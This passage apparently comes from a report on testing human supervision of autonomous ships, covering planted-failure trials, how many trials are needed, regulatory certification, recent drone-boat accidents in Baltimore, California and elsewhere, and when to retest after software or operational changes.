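If the machine errs in 5% of cases and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors, 1% of all cases still go wrong. But the machine often errs in cases that a person also finds hard, such as a faint contact or a small boat in rough water. If the supervisor catches only 30% of the errors, 3.5% of all cases go wrong.

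The choice of planted failures can greatly change a test's result. Suppose the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, half of them easy to spot and half hard, and the supervisor catches 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. About 19 errors get through. Testers who had planted only easy errors would have predicted two or three. They can avoid this underestimate by planting real mistakes from the machine's logs and recordings instead of inventing ones that look dramatic on a screen.

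### How many trials are enough

A supervisor who misses nothing in 300 trials may still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, which is the usual limit for ruling something out. Statisticians call the shortcut the "rule of three":

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a miss

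Showing that supervisors miss no more than one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. With one planted failure in each four-hour watch, those trials would take 12,000 hours, or about six working years on one simulator. This estimate also assumes that the trials are independent. Repeated trials with the same person are not, so if ten supervisors face 30 failures each, the 300 trials are mostly evidence about those ten people rather than supervisors in general.

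Few owners could do this, but they may not need to show such a low miss rate for the supervisor alone. If tests of the software show errors in 5 of every 1,000 encounters, and the owner can accept one uncorrected error per 1,000, the supervisor has to catch 80% of the errors. Catching all of 14 planted errors would support the claim that the supervisor can do this, as would missing no more than two of 30. These smaller tests are valid only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones.

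No regulator has set a figure for what is acceptable. IMO asks for the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship and leaves the owner to agree the criteria with the flag state. *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), calls the lack of specific requirements for autonomous hardware and software the main barrier to such ships. It argues that nobody can clearly define what verification should involve without them. An owner can at least choose the pass mark before the trials begin, so that the results do not influence it.

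### Trials at sea

A simulator includes only the failures its designers thought of, which is one reason IMO does not accept simulation as a replacement for full-scale tests. IMO does allow a ship to begin operating while it is still being tested. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate after it has accepted any simulation results and the individual systems have passed their tests. The certificate limits the trials to a set period and area.

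The test plan should cover unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states, and the tests should not create new hazards. IMO also wants extra safeguards during the trials, such as operating the vessel in a different mode from the one planned for final use. A vessel designed for veto mode might start in consent mode, with a crew on board.

An accident in Baltimore shows the danger of removing a safeguard for a test. On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing boat on the Patapsco River, and the rower jumped into the water just before impact. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the testers had to disable the vessel's anti-collision system for the test, and a reduced crew was observing from another boat. That crew had become the main safeguard against a collision, so the testers needed to know beforehand that it could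 see a low rowing boat and stop the vessel in time.

### The 2025 accidents off California

The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats during tests in California in the summer of 2025, the second of which was a collision between drones. In the first, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who attributed this to "an inadvertent command", based on a preliminary investigation.

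Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It crossed back and forth in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of it. After the captain fell into the water, the autonomous boat turned and came towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another towboat captain steered between them, and a third boat picked up the man in the water, who escaped serious injury.

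The mistaken message explains only how the accident began. One message should not have been enough to release the lock on a boat under tow, and the person in most danger needed a way to stop the engine. STPA is good at finding this kind of problem because analysts using it consider what happens if somebody gives a command at the wrong time, even when every part works as designed. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Those changes make the same mistake less likely, but they would not on their own let a towboat captain take over.

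In July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed. An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Navy declined to comment, so nobody outside it can say whether the second boat failed to detect the first, detected it and did not turn, or was following an instruction.

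### Separating the causes

Investigators learn more from an accident if they separate failures of perception, software, procedure and supervision, because each needs a different fix. The table separates these failures for the four accidents above.

| Accident | Perception | Software | Procedure | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Erie, August 2024 | Vessel could not assess traffic and was hard for others to see | No ability to avoid collisions | Monitoring rules did not suit the vessel or the waters | Passive |
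| Baltimore, August 2024 | Not known | Anti-collision system off | Test required it to be off | Reduced crew on another boat |
| California, June 2025 | No failure reported | Possible communication fault, from an anonymous source | Accidental command released the lock | Captain could see the danger but not stop the boat |
| California, July 2025 | Not known | Fault while the first boat lay stalled | Second boat still moving nearby | Not known |

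People were overseeing the vessels in all four cases. Better training might have helped the Lake Erie pilot, but not the towboat captain, who needed a stop control. Oversight failed each time, however, and these cases cannot show how often supervisors succeed, since prevented collisions seldom make the news.

Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that there were also problems on the other boat, whose driver never saw the research vessel, had folded down the radar mast and was not monitoring the radio or chart display. But only about a foot of the research vessel's hull showed above the water, and it had no horn or other audible warning. The NTSB wants the vessel's owner, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to test whether boaters likely to encounter its vessels can detect them, and to match remote monitoring to each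 vessel's actual autonomy, mode and location.

On 19 September 2025, a 22-metre boat carrying workers to a wind turbine off eastern England collided with X18, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long, which sank. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other, according to its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026). As of September 2026, it had not published the causes.

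### What the 2026 trials can establish

Seven companies began sea trials of medium-sized uncrewed vessels for the US Navy in the summer of 2026. According to *Prototype Warfare* (2026), an opinion article by Josh Richards in The Maritime Executive, the trials were due to end in December, and each company that completes them will receive $15 million. The Navy asked for vessels that can travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves. Richards points out that a long voyage demonstrates a vessel's engineering, while repeated work alongside crewed ships would show how commanders can use the vessels when communications degrade.

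Even if the supervisor missed nothing on a 100-hour voyage, the true rate could still be three misses in 100 hours, or one every 33, by the rule of three. Combining the seven vessels' results would give more hours, but their designs differ, so a good record for one is weak evidence about another.

Two uncrewed interceptor boats have already completed a smaller test programme, according to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026). The tests included operations in degraded environments and government-led assessments of their autonomy. HII, the builder, says the boats met the programme's success metrics. This is good evidence that they can do the job, but a buyer would also need results from planted failures to judge the oversight.

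### When to test again

Trial results apply only to the combination of software, people and waters tested. When a ship's hardware, software, operation or management changes, IMO expects the owner to re-evaluate the description of how the ship operates and, if that description changes, to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Major changes also call for an extra survey. These include some software updates, repairs after a serious failure and any change to the list of centres that may operate the ship.

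| Change | What the old trials may no longer show | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Which errors the machine makes, and how hard they are to notice | Old planted failures, plus new ones based on the updated software's mistakes |
| Another vessel for each operator | Time to correct action | Trials in which two vessels need help at once |
| New waters | How often the machine errs, and how far away it detects small boats | Tests with local traffic, or local recordings for the sonar aid |
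| New screen or alarm | What supervisors notice, and how soon | Silent failures and handovers |

An update can improve the software but make supervision look worse. In the earlier example, the machine made 25 easy errors and 25 hard ones, and the supervisor missed about 19 of them. If an update removes all the easy errors, 25 remain, and the supervisor still misses 17 or 18. The share of errors caught falls from 63% to 30%, and the number of correct overrides falls from about 31 to seven or eight. An owner who saw only that the error rate had halved might give each supervisor a second vessel, even though the remaining errors are the hard ones.

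The survey rule for software covers updates that may affect its compatibility, security or stability. An update that makes the vessel begin its turns a minute later might affect none of these and still leave the supervisor too little time to veto a turn. The owner therefore also needs to check whether each update changes what the supervisor sees, how long the supervisor has to act, or which errors are left for the supervisor to catch. If it does, the owner should run the relevant trials before the update reaches a vessel at sea.

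Results in service can also trigger a new assessment. A near miss that nobody reported at the time, a sudden change in overrides or a poor result in a routine drill suggests that the original trials no longer reflect current operation. Drills can continue on the simulator, where a missed failure is harmless. The sonar aid's owner can also occasionally insert a recording of a known ship into the live display, as airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags. The system must identify the recording as a test before anyone reports it as a real contact.
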